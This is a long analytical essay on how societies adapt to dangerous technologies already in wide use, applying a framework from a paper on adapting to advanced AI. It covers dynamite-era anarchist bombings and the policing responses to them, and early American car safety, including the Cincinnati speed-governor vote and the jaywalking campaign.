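# How societies have adapted to dangerous technologies already in wide use

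## What it means to adapt to a technology that cannot be recalled

Societal adaptation to a dangerous technology means making changes that reduce its harm while people continue to own and use it. Adaptation matters most when a technology has spread too widely to be recalled. Governments in the late nineteenth century hesitated to restrict dynamite because the mining and railway industries wanted it, and no large country today would consider confiscating its cars. In such cases, people instead change things around the technology, such as roads, laws, habits, hospitals and insurance.

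*Diffusion* is the spread of a technology to many users whom no one authority can list or supervise. *Restriction* is any attempt to limit who can make, hold or use the technology itself. *Adaptation* is any change elsewhere in society that reduces the harm from a given level of diffusion. If a city has fewer road deaths because half its residents sold their cars, that isn't adaptation, because the level of diffusion fell. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation in much this way, and compares it with the division in climate policy between cutting emissions and coping with the warming that happens anyway. The paper is about artificial intelligence, but the scheme is general, and the paper uses older cases such as smoking and pedestrian deaths to explain it.

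Most real policies mix restriction and adaptation, as driving licences do. Refusing a licence to a twelve-year-old is restriction, because it bars her from driving at all. Making an eighteen-year-old learn to brake on a wet road is adaptation, because he will be driving soon either way and will now do it better. Revoking licences does some of both, since it takes some bad drivers off the road and the threat of it makes many more ordinary drivers slow down. Any judgement of whether licensing "worked" therefore has to consider both the restriction and the adaptation.

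The boundary between adaptation and other measures is also unclear in places. Bernardi and colleagues contrast adaptation with "capability-modifying" measures, which include changes to what a technology can do and limits on who gets it. On a strict reading, a rule requiring airbags in every new car is capability-modifying, since it alters the car, yet they give the airbag as an example of adaptation. That seems right, because an airbag, like a guard rail, reduces the harm from crashes while leaving everybody free to own a car and drive it where they like.

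Some adaptation happens without a plan, as when pedestrians learn to look both ways. More of it takes deliberate effort, which can start before or after the harm. Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026), in *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, warn that once new technologies are released, it may be too late to shape their uses or prepare properly for the effects. This is a reason to use any head start, such as what Helen Toner, writing about AI, calls an adaptation buffer. Late measures can still help. With smoking, as Bernardi and colleagues point out, decades passed between wide understanding of the damage and measures to reduce it. The number of smokers in Britain still fell, though the delay harmed people who smoked during those decades.

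### From invention to injury

Bernardi and colleagues describe harm as a chain with five links: development, diffusion, use, initial harm and impact. Once a technology has been developed and become available to various people, one of them uses it in a way that could cause harm. A first harmful event follows, and then further losses, which might be measured in lives, money or damage to national security. Restriction works mostly on development and diffusion, while adaptation works on the later links. *Avoidance* makes harmful use harder or costlier. *Defence* makes harmful use less likely to end in harm once it occurs. *Remedy* limits the damage after the initial harm.

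Suppose a man drinks five pints and drives home. Development is the more than a century of carmaking that produced his car. Diffusion is the spread of cars to him and everyone else who has one. The National Safety Council's *Car Crash Deaths and Rates* reports 284.6 million vehicles and 238 million licensed drivers in the United States in 2023, too many for any police force to watch. Use begins when he pulls out of the car park. The initial harm comes when he hits a cyclist. The impact is that the cyclist loses a leg, then a job, and the cyclist's family has to live on less.

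Avoidance is anything that might have kept the drunk driver from driving. The barman could have stopped serving him, a friend could have taken his keys, or a late bus could have given him a cheaper way home. Roadside breath tests and prison sentences also count, even though a sentence comes after the offence. Bernardi and colleagues explain that a penalty works in advance by deterring the next driver, who believes the threat because courts have carried it out before.

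Defence covers measures that can still prevent a collision once a drunk driver is on the road. A kerb between the cycle lane and the traffic might do so, as might street lighting or automatic brakes. Remedy covers what follows a collision, including the ambulance, surgery, insurance payments and retraining. Compensation can replace an injured cyclist's lost wages, and in principle exceed them, but it can't restore a lost leg.

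A cyclist's helmet is a remedy if the initial harm is the collision, but a defence if it is the head injury. Bernardi and colleagues concede that in accidents the definition of "initial harm" is a matter of choice, and the choice matters little. The scheme is most useful as a checklist. A town that has spent its whole budget on breath tests can use it to notice that it has done nothing to protect cyclists from the drunk drivers who are still on the road.

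Deliberate attacks fit the same chain, except that the initial harm is now the success of the first step in an attacker's plan. In Bernardi and colleagues' running example, a criminal uses AI to automate emails that trick a company's staff into giving him access to sensitive files. The company can keep staff contact details out of his reach (avoidance), train employees and let very few of them open the files (defence), and plant false documents on its servers so that what he steals is less useful (remedy). Unlike the drunk driver, the thief will look for gaps in these protections.

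### Which dangerous technologies spread

Audrey Kurth Cronin, who studies terrorism and security at American University, has a theory of how technologies diffuse, and in particular how violent groups acquire new weapons. *Technology and Strategic Surprise* (Cronin 2020) distinguishes closed from open technological innovation. States or scientific elites control closed innovation, which is expensive, secret and slow, and produces things like nuclear weapons, radar and jet fighters. Commerce drives open innovation, and the public can buy the results, tinker with them and find uses the inventors never had in mind. In Cronin's terms, nuclear weapons *proliferate*, with governments tracking their spread, while telegraphs, radios and cars *diffuse*. Experts on closed technology speak of "dual use", meaning military and civilian, but Cronin prefers "multiuse" for open technology. *Terrorist Innovation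 in the Digital Age*, her short statement of the theory, lists four kinds of user: professionals, "prosumers" (amateurs with near-professional skill), hobbyists and ordinary consumers.

She thinks the late nineteenth century is a better precedent for the present than the twentieth, which misleads strategists because its technological development was mostly closed. Alfred Nobel experimented with nitroglycerin in a shed behind the family home, Marconi built his radio in an attic, and the Wright brothers worked in a home workshop. By her account, high explosives, radio and aeroplanes each cost less than $1,000 to develop, and none began in a government programme. Anyone could buy explosives at a hardware shop or by post. She argues that the present open period began in about 1993, when the United States deliberately opened publicly funded information technology to commercial development. It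 has since let small groups do three things that used to take an army: mobilise people, project force at a distance and coordinate complex systems.

Her book *Power to the People* (2019) adds a list of the traits that make a technology attractive to terrorists. Ruth Howes, who reviewed the book for the American Physical Society, thought the list was the most valuable part of its conclusion. The technology must be accessible, simple to use, easy to carry and conceal, effective, and useful for many purposes. It is usually not cutting edge. People buy it off the shelf, combine it with other new technologies and put it to unexpected uses, and it has some symbolic meaning. Hammes (2020), summarizing the same list in *Terror and Technology From Dynamite to Drones*, adds low cost. He also reports the book's finding that the vast majority of 1,291 recorded bombings took place within 150 miles of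 a high-explosives factory. This fits the idea that attacks follow supply, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because factories probably stood near mines, railways and towns, where the bombers and their targets were too.

One point the reviewers dispute is how much the open/closed distinction explains. Cronin's two main historical cases are dynamite and the Kalashnikov rifle. According to Stiles (2023), in *SWJ Book Review − Power to the People*, Cronin classes the Kalashnikov as a product of closed innovation. The Soviet army kept it secret at first, but Moscow then shared it with allies, other states copied it, and it became, in the book's phrase, the "most widely distributed and available firearm in history". A technology with a closed origin can therefore still spread widely. The distinction seems better at describing how a technology circulates at a given time than at predicting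 its spread from how it was invented.

In *Roundtable XII-14*, a published exchange of reviews (Law, Avant and colleagues, 2021), Deborah Avant asked why Cronin's book covers dynamite and the Kalashnikov rather than, for example, other small arms. Cronin replied that she had never meant to take a random sample and wanted to know why two standout weapons had the effect they did. A list of traits drawn only from successful weapons would be worth little, since the unsuccessful ones might share every trait on it. But Cronin says she also examined explosives that did not catch on as dynamite did, including guncotton and gelignite, and that comparison is the part of her work that could test the list.

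Avant's more serious objection was that the book, as she read it, assumes state power usually manages violence well, when states also use new technology to do harm. She added that nearly every trait on the list also makes a technology useful to harmless people. If so, a regulator can't use the list to decide what to ban. Cronin answered that her subject was violence from below and that the book does describe abuses by governments. On the useful traits, she offered little beyond a call for a middle way between repression and neglect.

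In his Air University Press review, *Power to the People*, air force captain Matthew Ormsbee objected to the book's jump from dynamite and a rifle to social media and 3D printing. He argued that explosives and rifles are lethal by nature and that nobody can take them back after release, whereas software companies can patch their products and ban users. Jennifer Spindel observed in the roundtable that Nobel collected no information on who used his dynamite, while drones made by the Chinese company DJI sent location data to the manufacturer at every launch.

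### How to tell whether adaptation has worked

The *exposure-adjusted rate*, which is harm divided by the amount of use, is a better measure than total harm of whether people have learned to live with a technology. The Federal Highway Administration's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900* (2025) lists 36 American road deaths in 1900, a rate of 36 per 100 million vehicle miles. For 2025, the road safety regulator NHTSA estimates 36,640 deaths, a rate of 1.10, in its *Early Estimates of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate by Sub-Categories* (2026). Deaths rose about a thousandfold, while the risk per mile fell by a factor of more than thirty. Total harm still matters, because a country that halves its death rate per mile while tripling its driving will have 50% more road deaths.

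The choice of divisor can also determine whether risk appears to rise or fall. Between 1900 and 1907, in the same series, deaths per 100 million miles rose from 36.00 to 40.35, while deaths per 100,000 registered vehicles fell from 450 to about 406. Both figures are right, and they moved in opposite directions because the average car covered fewer miles in 1907. Sources also differ on the number of deaths. For 2024, NHTSA gives 39,254 traffic deaths and the National Safety Council gives 42,789, because the Council includes deaths up to a year after the crash and deaths off the public road. Risk is harder to measure for guns than for cars, because nobody records the hours people spend carrying a gun.

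A falling rate does not show that any particular measure caused the fall. *Fatality Facts 2024 State by state* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), lists the mix of vehicles, speeds, laws, emergency care, weather and terrain among the factors that affect road death rates. Researchers need to compare the result of a measure with what would have happened without it. Since no one can observe that directly, they look for a trial or for a similar place that did not adopt it. Hammes makes such a comparison when he credits regulation with reducing dynamite bombings in Europe and observes that they continued in the United States, which did not regulate, until the country dealt with the social causes. The comparison is suggestive, but Europe and the United States differed in many ways besides their explosives laws.

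*Displacement* occurs when offenders who are blocked from one method, place or supplier switch to another. A checkpoint on the main road may send drunk drivers down the back streets, and a bomber who can't get dynamite may buy a pistol. Even partial displacement can undermine a measure's results. But the switch can also reduce harm, since someone who moves from bombs to pistols will probably kill fewer people. The effect on the blocked method alone therefore doesn't show whether a measure worked.

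The benefits of a safety measure have to be weighed against its financial cost and its effect on liberty. The financial cost is easier to measure. IIHS's *Fatality Facts 2024 Yearly snapshot* (2026) cites a government estimate that crashes cost the American economy $340 billion a year, so an expensive measure that prevents a modest share of them may pay for itself. The effect on liberty is harder to measure. Breath tests stop sober drivers as well as drunk ones. Far more seriously, the anarchist bombings were followed by the Palmer Raids of 1919, which Cronin, in her reply to Law and colleagues, includes among "horrible abuses of state power". Hammes sees a later harm of the same kind in the over-militarised American police that emerged from two decades of hardening the country against terrorism.

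People most easily overlook the harm that an adaptation shifts onto others. Occupants of passenger vehicles made up 58% of American crash deaths in 2024, according to IIHS's *Fatality Facts 2024 Passenger vehicle occupants* (2026). A safety feature that protects only those occupants does nothing for the people who make up the other 42%, and if it works by making cars heavier, it may kill more of them.

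### Why these cases, and how they differ

In at least some large countries, restrictions on explosives, cars, guns, encryption, malware, spam and cheap drones eventually failed, covered only part of the problem, or were dropped by governments. These technologies then stayed in use long enough to leave a record of what societies tried. Societies survived all of them, which limits what anyone can infer from these cases.

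These technologies differ in who or what causes the harm. Most harm from cars is accidental, and road hazards do not adapt to safety measures. Malware and spam are deliberate, so attackers learn from each defence, and there is a constant worry that they will shift to other methods or targets. Dynamite, guns and drones cause both accidental and deliberate harm, and a measure that works against one may be useless against the other. A safer detonator, for example, protects miners but does nothing to stop an assassin. Encryption injures nobody directly. Its harm lies in the crimes it hides from the police, and the same code protects everyone else's messages and bank accounts.

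The other large difference is between physical goods and software. Dynamite has to be made in a factory and transported, and each stick explodes only once, though a Kalashnikov lasts for decades. Because physical goods have to be made and moved, governments have some chance of finding a *chokepoint*, a step that most harmful uses must pass through and that few actors control, such as a chemical supplier. A malicious program costs nothing to copy and needs no materials, so its chokepoints, if it has any, lie elsewhere, such as at the bank that handles the payment. But as Ormsbee noticed, a software maker can send the same repair to every user at once, which a gunsmith cannot do, although the repair protects only the people who install it.

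## Dynamite and the anarchist bombings, 1867 to 1920

Alfred Nobel invented dynamite to make blasting safer. Nitroglycerine, the strongest explosive on sale in the early 1860s, was a liquid so sensitive to knocks that it often killed people who made or carried it. An explosion in 1864 killed Nobel's younger brother. Nobel found that nitroglycerine soaked into a solid was much harder to set off by accident and could usually be dropped safely. He patented the mixture as dynamite in 1867.

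Mines, quarries and railway builders bought dynamite in bulk. In the roundtable by Law and colleagues, Boyd Brown recounts how Nobel tried to keep control through patents and his own factories around the world. Competitors got around these controls by mixing nitroglycerine with other stabilisers, and there were eventually as many as 125 varieties. Armies, which might otherwise have wanted to keep dynamite secret, found it too shattering for artillery. Governments remained reluctant to restrict it even after a run of accidents and attacks. A ban would have sent tunnellers back to weaker gunpowder or more dangerous liquid nitroglycerine, and no government could have closed its neighbours' factories.

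### Licences, distances and accident reports

Britain regulated explosives because of accidents, several years before the first dynamite campaign against its cities. In 1864 a gunpowder explosion at Erith, on the Thames, killed ten people and damaged property 20 miles away. Standing Well Back's *Echoes of the Past* recounts that people living near other powder stores then wrote to the Home Secretary to ask for oversight, and that an army officer inspected many of the sites. In 1874 a barge blew up on the Regent's Canal in London. That explosion exposed the weakness of the existing law, according to The National Archives' *Records of the Home Office, Explosives Inspectorate*, and Parliament passed the Explosives Act in 1875.

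Under the *Explosives Act 1875*, anyone who wanted to make or store explosives needed permission, from the Home Secretary for a factory or large magazine and from the local authority for a small store. The government exempted its own establishments. A factory's licence had to set how many people could work in each building and how much gunpowder it could hold, given its distance from the others. Requiring a licence was a restriction, but the limits in it were closer to remedy, since they reduced the harm to workers and neighbouring buildings when one blew up. Section 63 required occupiers to report explosions and fires, and inspectors under Vivian Majendie, a former artillery officer, reported to the Home Secretary every year.

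Their figures suggest that the Act worked where it applied. In 1905, according to the summary in Hopler (2007), in *Accidents From Explosives in 1905*, accidents killed 50 people and injured 348, but 43 of the deaths and 312 of the injuries happened during blasting or in other circumstances outside the Act's controls. The Evening Post's *Accidents Avoided* (1923) gives annual figures with no deaths in factories under the Act, for the first time since inspection began, and 52 deaths in illegal manufacture and in activities outside the Act. Without the tonnage made and used, these counts can't be converted into rates adjusted for exposure, so some of the improvement may reflect a change in output. Still, factories were few and fixed, while blasting went on in mines and quarries all over the country and remained dangerous for decades. A minister's answer in Hansard (1938) puts deaths from explosives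 and shot-firing in British mines at 279 between 1929 and 1937.

### The attacks and their toll

The Act was in full force between 1881 and 1885, but it did not stop the Fenians from setting off dynamite in British cities. They were Irish nationalists based in the United States who hoped to provoke a rebellion in Ireland, and their targets included the London Underground, Scotland Yard and the chamber of the House of Commons. In *The International Campaign Against Anarchist Terrorism, 1880–1930s*, the historian Richard Bach Jensen (2009) calls them probably the originators of the first modern terrorist campaign. They had no connection with the anarchists, who wanted to abolish the state. A minority of anarchists had taken up "propaganda by the deed", which came to mean that an assassination or a bomb could rouse the masses where pamphlets had failed.

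In Chicago on 4 May 1886, somebody threw a bomb at police breaking up a labour rally near Haymarket Square. Seven policemen and at least four other people died, some of them from police gunfire. In Paris in 1892, the anarchist Ravachol bombed the apartment buildings of a judge and a prosecutor. Auguste Vaillant threw a bomb into the Chamber of Deputies in December 1893. A week after Vaillant was executed, Émile Henry bombed the Café Terminus, whose customers had nothing to do with the government, and in June 1894 an Italian anarchist stabbed President Carnot to death in Lyon. The deadliest of these bombings was at the Barcelona opera house in 1893, which killed twenty people, according to the magazine Overland, and was ostensibly a reprisal for an execution.

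The worst single attack came on 16 September 1920, when a large dynamite bomb full of iron slugs exploded on Wall Street. Jensen gives 33 dead and over 200 injured, while *The Era of Propaganda by the Deed* (2019), a chapter in a handbook on anarchism, gives 38 dead. Several historians suspect Mario Buda, an Italian anarchist, but no court convicted anyone.

Jensen counts at least 160 people killed and about 500 injured by anarchists outside Russia between 1880 and 1914. His later count, quoted in *The Era of Propaganda by the Deed*, is more than 200 dead and over 750 injured, but it covers 1878 to 1914 and includes alleged as well as real anarchist attacks. After the revolution of 1905, political killers murdered some 4,000 people in Russia in two years, and anarchists may have been responsible for half of those deaths.

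Industrial accidents killed far more people than anarchist attacks outside Russia did. At the 1905 rate, three or four years of British explosives accidents would have killed as many people as the anarchists killed in sixteen countries over three and a half decades. The comparison is inexact because the accident figures include gunpowder as well as dynamite, which widens the gap, and Jensen's totals include shootings and stabbings, which narrows it. Governments worried more about the anarchists because they chose their victims for effect and newspaper coverage magnified that effect. Between 1894 and 1912 anarchists killed seven monarchs, presidents and prime ministers, more than any other terrorist group in history. All seven were shot or stabbed, so even perfect control of dynamite would not have saved them.

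### Emergency laws and political police

Britain's second explosives law dealt with people rather than premises. In April 1883 police arrested a Fenian who was making nitroglycerine behind a shop in Birmingham and so did not need a licensed factory. Days later, on Monday 9 April, the Home Secretary, William Harcourt, introduced the bill that became the Explosive Substances Act, and both Houses passed it that night.

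Under the Act, as The Spectator's *News of the Week* reported, officials could question witnesses on oath before the police had arrested anyone, and the witnesses had to answer even if they incriminated themselves. The accused carried the burden of proof, and preparing an attack could bring fourteen years' penal servitude. The Commons hardly challenged these provisions. In the Lords, Hansard records a motion to set aside the rule against taking two stages of a bill in one day, on the ground that speed was "essentially necessary for the public safety". Lord Salisbury denounced the bill there, to the dismay of his friends. The Spectator's *The Dynamite Bill* defended the haste by comparing the country to a ship on fire, where people must obey the officers or face disaster. The Fenian campaign ended two years later, but British prosecutors still use the Act.

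London's police also set up the Special Branch, a political section that investigated plots and guarded people in high office. Jensen credits it with preventing several anarchist bombings in the 1890s, and anarchists attacked no monarch or statesman on British soil. In the same decade, Britain and France built facilities where specialists could dispose of recovered bombs. Guarding leaders became routine in other countries too. Italy created a special unit for its king in 1900, and the US Secret Service took over the full-time protection of the president in 1902. Guards were a defence against pistols as well as dynamite, and they did not depend on the police finding every anarchist first.

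France responded to the attacks partly by restricting speech. Parliament stiffened the penalties for bombings in April 1892, after Ravachol's attacks. In December 1893, within days of Vaillant's bomb, it criminalized praising such attacks or belonging to a group that planned them. In July 1894, after Carnot's murder, it took cases of anarchist propaganda away from juries and let courts forbid newspapers to report the trials. Henry's bomb and Carnot's murder both came after the December laws, so those laws did not deter either attacker. The attacks did subside after July 1894, but French anarchists were moving into the trade unions at about the same time. Repression may have unintentionally contributed to that move. Émile Pouget, an anarchist who fled to England that year, saw there what a mass labour movement could do and became an advocate of revolutionary trade unionism.

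### Police forces across borders

Anarchists could cross most frontiers without a passport, and police had few reliable ways to identify them. In Switzerland in September 1898, an Italian anarchist killed Empress Elisabeth of Austria, and Italy invited the other European governments to a conference in Rome. Delegations from 21 countries met there in November and December, and all but Britain accepted the final report. The French ambassador thought the final protocol was worthless.

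He was partly right, since several of the recommendations on new laws and expulsions were not carried out. The useful work happened in two private meetings initiated by the British delegate, Sir Howard Vincent, where police officials agreed to share information. The conference also spread the *portrait parlé*, a French system for describing a face by fixed features such as the shape of the ear, which an officer could learn in thirty two-hour lessons. And it encouraged more countries to deny the killers of heads of state the protection that extradition treaties gave to political offenders. Vincent claimed that the meeting had prevented anarchist outrages for a year and a half. This was a limited claim, because that period ended at about the time an anarchist shot King Umberto of Italy, in July 1900.

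After another anarchist shot President McKinley in 1901, Germany and Russia pressed for a firmer agreement. Ten governments signed a secret protocol at St Petersburg on 14 March 1904. It set rules for expelling anarchists, asked each country to set up a central office on anarchism, and let police forces write to each other directly. Spain and Portugal joined within months. Anarchists had recently killed Italy's king and the American president, but both countries stayed out, as did France and Britain. Italy feared that its neighbours would send thousands of anarchists home. By 1914 Switzerland, Sweden, Norway and Portugal were again insisting that police communicate through diplomatic channels.

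Jensen argues that both agreements were part of a general improvement in European police intelligence, but concedes that researchers cannot yet identify a specific attack that either one stopped. Police cooperated best between two countries at a time, without the publicity or the quarrels over principle that a general treaty brought.

The United States did not sign the protocol and could hardly have carried it out, because it had no national police force. Instead, Congress passed a law in 1903 that barred anarchists from entering the country. Until 1919 this law kept out or removed only about fifty people, according to Jensen (2014), in *The Pre-1914 Anarchist “Lone Wolf” Terrorist and Governmental Responses*. Its focus on foreigners was also questionable. Jensen (2015), in *Anarchist Terrorism and Global Diasporas, 1878–1914*, found that radicals emigrated but that, with few exceptions,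 emigration did not turn people into terrorists, and McKinley's killer was born in Detroit. Congress first required licences for explosives during the First World War, let the system lapse in peacetime and passed a permanent licensing law only in 1970.

### Why the bombings subsided

As part of his case for regulation, Hammes reports that anarchists and trade unionists carried out 216 bombings in the largely unregulated United States between 1867 and 1934. Licensing very probably made theft and casual purchase harder, but it is a poor explanation for the whole decline in Europe. Britain had already licensed its explosives factories for years when the Fenians attacked. Spain passed special laws in 1894 and 1896, but bombings and assassinations continued there well into the next century. In Italy, anarchist terrorism almost disappeared as a political issue after 1900 under Giovanni Giolitti,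 who refused to pass any new anti-anarchist laws, first as interior minister and then as prime minister.

There is better evidence that policing prevented attacks. In 1894 somebody bombed the Italian parliament and two ministries, and the police never found out who. After Umberto's murder, Italy posted officers to New York, Buenos Aires, London and other cities to hire informers among emigrants. In June 1906 the police found bombs in an anarchist barber's shop in Ancona and, two weeks later, three more beside a railway line on which the king was about to travel. In 1911 they arrested three men who apparently meant to attack him in Turin, two of whom had just arrived from New York with arms and explosives. The police's own agents provocateurs had encouraged some of the plots foiled in these years, so a count of foiled attacks would overstate the police's success.

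Harsh policing, on the other hand, produced more violence. In June 1896 a bomb killed twelve people at a religious procession in Barcelona. The Spanish police did not know who had thrown it, and arrested more than 400 anarchists, republicans and other radicals. Guards tortured prisoners in the fortress of Montjuich until some confessed, and a military court condemned to death five men who were almost certainly innocent. An Italian anarchist, Michele Angiolillo, saw the scars on a released prisoner and shot the Spanish prime minister in August 1897. Jensen notes, however, that Spain then had more than five years without anarchist terrorism, and he gives repression some of the credit, along with economic recovery and milder treatment of prisoners and workers. The attacks resumed in 1903.

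Legal trade unions fit the pattern of anarchist violence better than the spread of the vote does. French men could vote long before Ravachol's bombings. Spain gave the vote to all adult men in 1890, just before its worst bombings, although local bosses rigged the elections. Italy did not follow until 1912, when attacks had already become rare. By 1900 Britain had more than twice as many union members as Germany and four times as many as France, and it largely avoided anarchist terrorism. In Italy and France, unions and strikes gave angry workers a more hopeful alternative to bombing. The violence continued in Spain, where employers and the government fought the unions and they stayed weak.

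Anarchists themselves also turned against the bombings. By 1888 Johann Most, who had once promoted bombing in his newspaper, was complaining that the public saw anarchists as knife-wielding bomb throwers. *The Era of Propaganda by the Deed* dates the general rejection of such attacks to the mid-1890s. But nobody could order the attackers to stop, since almost all of them acted alone or in tiny groups, and the killings of Elisabeth, Umberto and McKinley all came after the movement had rejected such attacks. The movement could only stop making heroes of the attackers. In government, Giolitti also tried to keep them from being seen as heroes. When a young man tried to kill the king in 1912, Giolitti avoided the word "anarchist" and kept the man's picture out of most newspapers, so that Italians came to see such people as delinquents or lunatics.

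Jensen concludes that anarchist violence declined mainly because of economic, social and political changes and this effort to play down the threat, and that good intelligence helped. The contrast between Italy and Spain supports this conclusion. But Spain was poorer and worse policed as well as more repressive, so a comparison of only these two countries cannot show how much each factor contributed. Anarchist violence surged again after the First World War in Italy, Spain and the United States, before prosperity ended it in some countries and dictators crushed it in others.

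### Convictions, censorship and the FBI

Like the five men in Barcelona, the eight anarchists tried in Chicago after the Haymarket bombing were convicted without good evidence that they had thrown a bomb. The prosecution never established who did. Four of the eight were hanged in 1887, and a fifth killed himself in his cell. In 1893 the governor of Illinois, John Altgeld, pardoned the surviving three and condemned the trial as unfair. The historian Timothy Messer-Kruse has since defended the trial by the standards of its day, but most accounts still treat it as a miscarriage of justice. The trial also failed to deter anarchists, because the dead men became known to them everywhere as the "Haymarket martyrs".

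Otto von Bismarck in Germany and Francesco Crispi in Italy invoked the fear of anarchists to pass laws that their governments then used to suppress socialist parties, which did not support terrorism. Secret policing also created new dangers. In 1902 an informer whom the Italian police in London had recently dismissed bought a revolver with their money, travelled to Brussels and fired three shots at the king of the Belgians. In Barcelona the authorities paid Juan Rull to find bombs while he was planting them himself. The new institutions also outlived the danger. London's Special Branch, founded to combat the Fenians, lasted until 2006.

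In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan write that the terrorism that followed the invention of dynamite "catalyzed" the growth of the FBI's surveillance. They give no evidence for this, and the dates support only a narrower claim. The Justice Department founded the Bureau of Investigation, renamed the FBI in 1935, when dynamite was already four decades old. It created the bureau in 1908 because it wanted its own detectives, mainly for matters such as land fraud and antitrust. The most shocking anarchist attack on American soil before then, McKinley's murder, was committed with a pistol and led to a stronger Secret Service.

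Dynamite's link to the Bureau of Investigation dates from 1919. At the end of April anarchists posted thirty bombs to prominent people, including a Bureau agent. On 2 June bombs exploded almost simultaneously at the homes of officials in seven cities, including that of the Attorney General, Mitchell Palmer. That summer Palmer set up a Radical Division and put J. Edgar Hoover, then aged 24, in charge of it. Hoover built a huge card index of suspected radicals, and the Palmer Raids began within months. The bombs helped to create the Bureau's system for watching political suspects, but so did the fear of Bolshevism and the war, during which the Bureau had already investigated draft resisters and suspected spies. The Wall Street bomb exploded in 1920, too late to have started any of this. Hoover became head of the Bureau in 1924 and stayed until he died in 1972.

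## Cars before safety standards, 1900 to 1965

According to the FHWA table of road deaths, motor vehicles killed 172 people in the United States in 1904, when the country had about 55,000 vehicles. In 1929 it had 26.7 million vehicles and 29,592 road deaths. The federal government had no power over car design until 1966. Before then, Americans adapted through city ordinances, state licences, road building and publicity, and by changing their ideas about what streets were for.

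### The street before 1920

People in American cities around 1900 thought of the street as a public space, open to anyone who did not endanger or obstruct others. They crossed where they liked, stopped to talk and let their children play in the road. The historian Peter Norton recounts in *When Cities Treated Cars as Dangerous Intruders* that in 1914 the Chamber of Commerce in Rome, New York, had to ask residents not to manicure their nails on the streetcar tracks. When a car hit someone, judges and newspapers usually blamed the driver. Bruce Cobb, a New York City magistrate, held drivers responsible even for the safety of a pedestrian who darted diagonally across a busy road. In 1923 a judge in the city's traffic court said that driving was a privilege, which the state could limit or withdraw. Juries tended to make the motorist pay regardless of who had caused the accident.

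Norton (2007), in *Street Rivals*, puts the median state speed limit for cities at ten miles an hour in 1906. Indiana's was eight, and by 1919 the state had raised it only to ten. Limits this low would have held cars to about the pace of horses, but the police could hardly enforce them.

Traffic killed about 200,000 Americans between 1920 and 1929. About three in four of those killed in cities were pedestrians, and half of those pedestrians were children under 16, according to 99% Invisible's *The Modern Moloch*, a programme made with Norton. Cities held "safety weeks" in which parade floats showed cars as demons, and bereaved parents dedicated monuments to their children. Local car dealers and motoring clubs usually backed these campaigns at first because they saw the deaths as a threat to their business.

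### The Cincinnati vote

Cincinnati began by restricting both drivers and pedestrians. Its 1917 ordinance limited cars to eight miles an hour in the business district and confined pedestrians to sidewalks and crosswalks, according to Cincinnati Magazine's *Cincinnati Surrendered To The Automobile When Jaywalking Was Outlawed*. Motorists generally ignored the limit, and when a policeman grabbed the arm of a woman crossing an intersection diagonally, she hit him.

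In June 1922 a committee began collecting signatures for an ordinance requiring every car in the city to have a governor, a device that would keep it from exceeding 25 miles an hour. Governors would have prevented drivers from speeding even on impulse, but they would also have removed much of the advantage of owning a car. Some 42,000 people signed, more than a tenth of the population. In November 1923 the ordinance lost by 92,427 votes to 14,012, so at least about two-thirds of the signers had voted against it or not voted.

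Opponents of the ordinance had far more money. Cincinnati Magazine reports that 2,200 donors gave $7,365.50 to defeat it, while supporters spent $1,392.66, all from one manufacturer who had hit a four-year-old boy with his car in 1915. Full-page advertisements warned that the ordinance would build a wall around the city, because visitors would need speed governors too. Opponents also pointed out, correctly, that a driver could shift into neutral and coast downhill at any speed. The measure lost by more than six to one, and money probably doesn't explain a margin that large. The Central Labor Council and the Academy of Medicine opposed it along with the Chamber of Commerce, and a rule for a single city was awkward even for people who wanted slower cars. Governors still had support after the vote. In a survey published in 1926, two-thirds of police chiefs favoured them, at an average limit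 of 35 miles an hour.

### The campaign against jaywalking

Norton argues that the experience in Cincinnati, more than any other, taught car makers, dealers and motoring clubs that they had to fight for the car's place in the city. They called themselves "motordom". Charles Hayes, president of the Chicago Motor Club, had already warned that publicity about deaths could lead to "almost unbearable restrictions" unless city people came to believe that streets were for vehicles.

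A "jay" was a country bumpkin, and a "jaywalker" was someone who did not know how to walk in a city. Motoring groups, police and some safety reformers used ridicule to spread the term. In San Francisco in 1920, campaigners pulled pedestrians into mock courtrooms on the street. In Grand Rapids in 1921, Boy Scouts handed out cards explaining that cutting corners had been permissible among horses but was now dangerous. One couple who crossed wherever they pleased received about fifteen cards. At a New York parade, a clown let a slow Model T run into him repeatedly. Critics responded with the term "jay driver", but it never caught on.

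Los Angeles got pedestrians to obey traffic rules after earlier rules and painted crossings had failed there, as they had elsewhere. In 1924 a traffic commission dominated by motoring interests hired Miller McClintock, a Harvard doctoral student, to draft an ordinance, which took effect in January 1925. It required downtown pedestrians to keep to crosswalks and obey signals. Where there was no signal, they could stop traffic by raising a hand, but nobody did, because nobody believed the cars would stop. The local automobile club persuaded the city to delay enforcement while every radio station broadcast talks on the new rules. Police then mostly whistled at offenders instead of fining them, and bystanders' laughter sent the offenders back to the kerb. A year later a reporter found pedestrians obeying the signals, and other cities copied the code.

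The National Automobile Chamber of Commerce, which represented every major manufacturer except Ford, tried to influence how newspapers reported accidents. It gave them blank accident report forms, decided from the completed forms who was to blame, and sent its conclusions back for publication. George Graham, who proposed the scheme, announced before the first forms came in that pedestrians were at fault in most accidents. By November 1924, Cobb was complaining that it had become fashionable to blame jaywalking for 70 to 90% of accidents. Norton searched five large newspapers and found 124 articles containing the word in 1924, compared with 119 in all the years up to 1922.

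Later statistics on pedestrian fault partly reflect this history. *Jay Walker to Blame for Half of the Deaths by Auto*, an undated newspaper item, cites figures from a safety council named after the car-parts maker Stewart-Warner. The council listed children playing in the street among the pedestrians' faults. The newspaper column *Pedestrian Faults* quotes a National Safety Council finding that the pedestrian had broken a traffic law or acted unsafely in 67% of fatal pedestrian accidents in 1937. Some of those people had no doubt stepped out without looking, but the figure also partly reflects a change in the law, because many cities had outlawed ordinary ways of crossing only since about 1920.

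Historians disagree about how much the public wanted streets to be given over to cars. Norton (2008), in *Fighting Traffic*, argues that motoring interests had to change people's idea of what streets were for before engineers could rebuild them, and he denies elsewhere that a democratic majority chose the result. Other historians, including Scott Bottles in a study of Los Angeles, think the public preferred to drive and got the streets it wanted. The Cincinnati vote gives Bottles some support, because ordinary voters rejected the strictest limit on offer. But they were voting on one device, not on whether children should give up the street, and most city families in the 1920s did not own a car.

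### Licences, signals, insurance and roads

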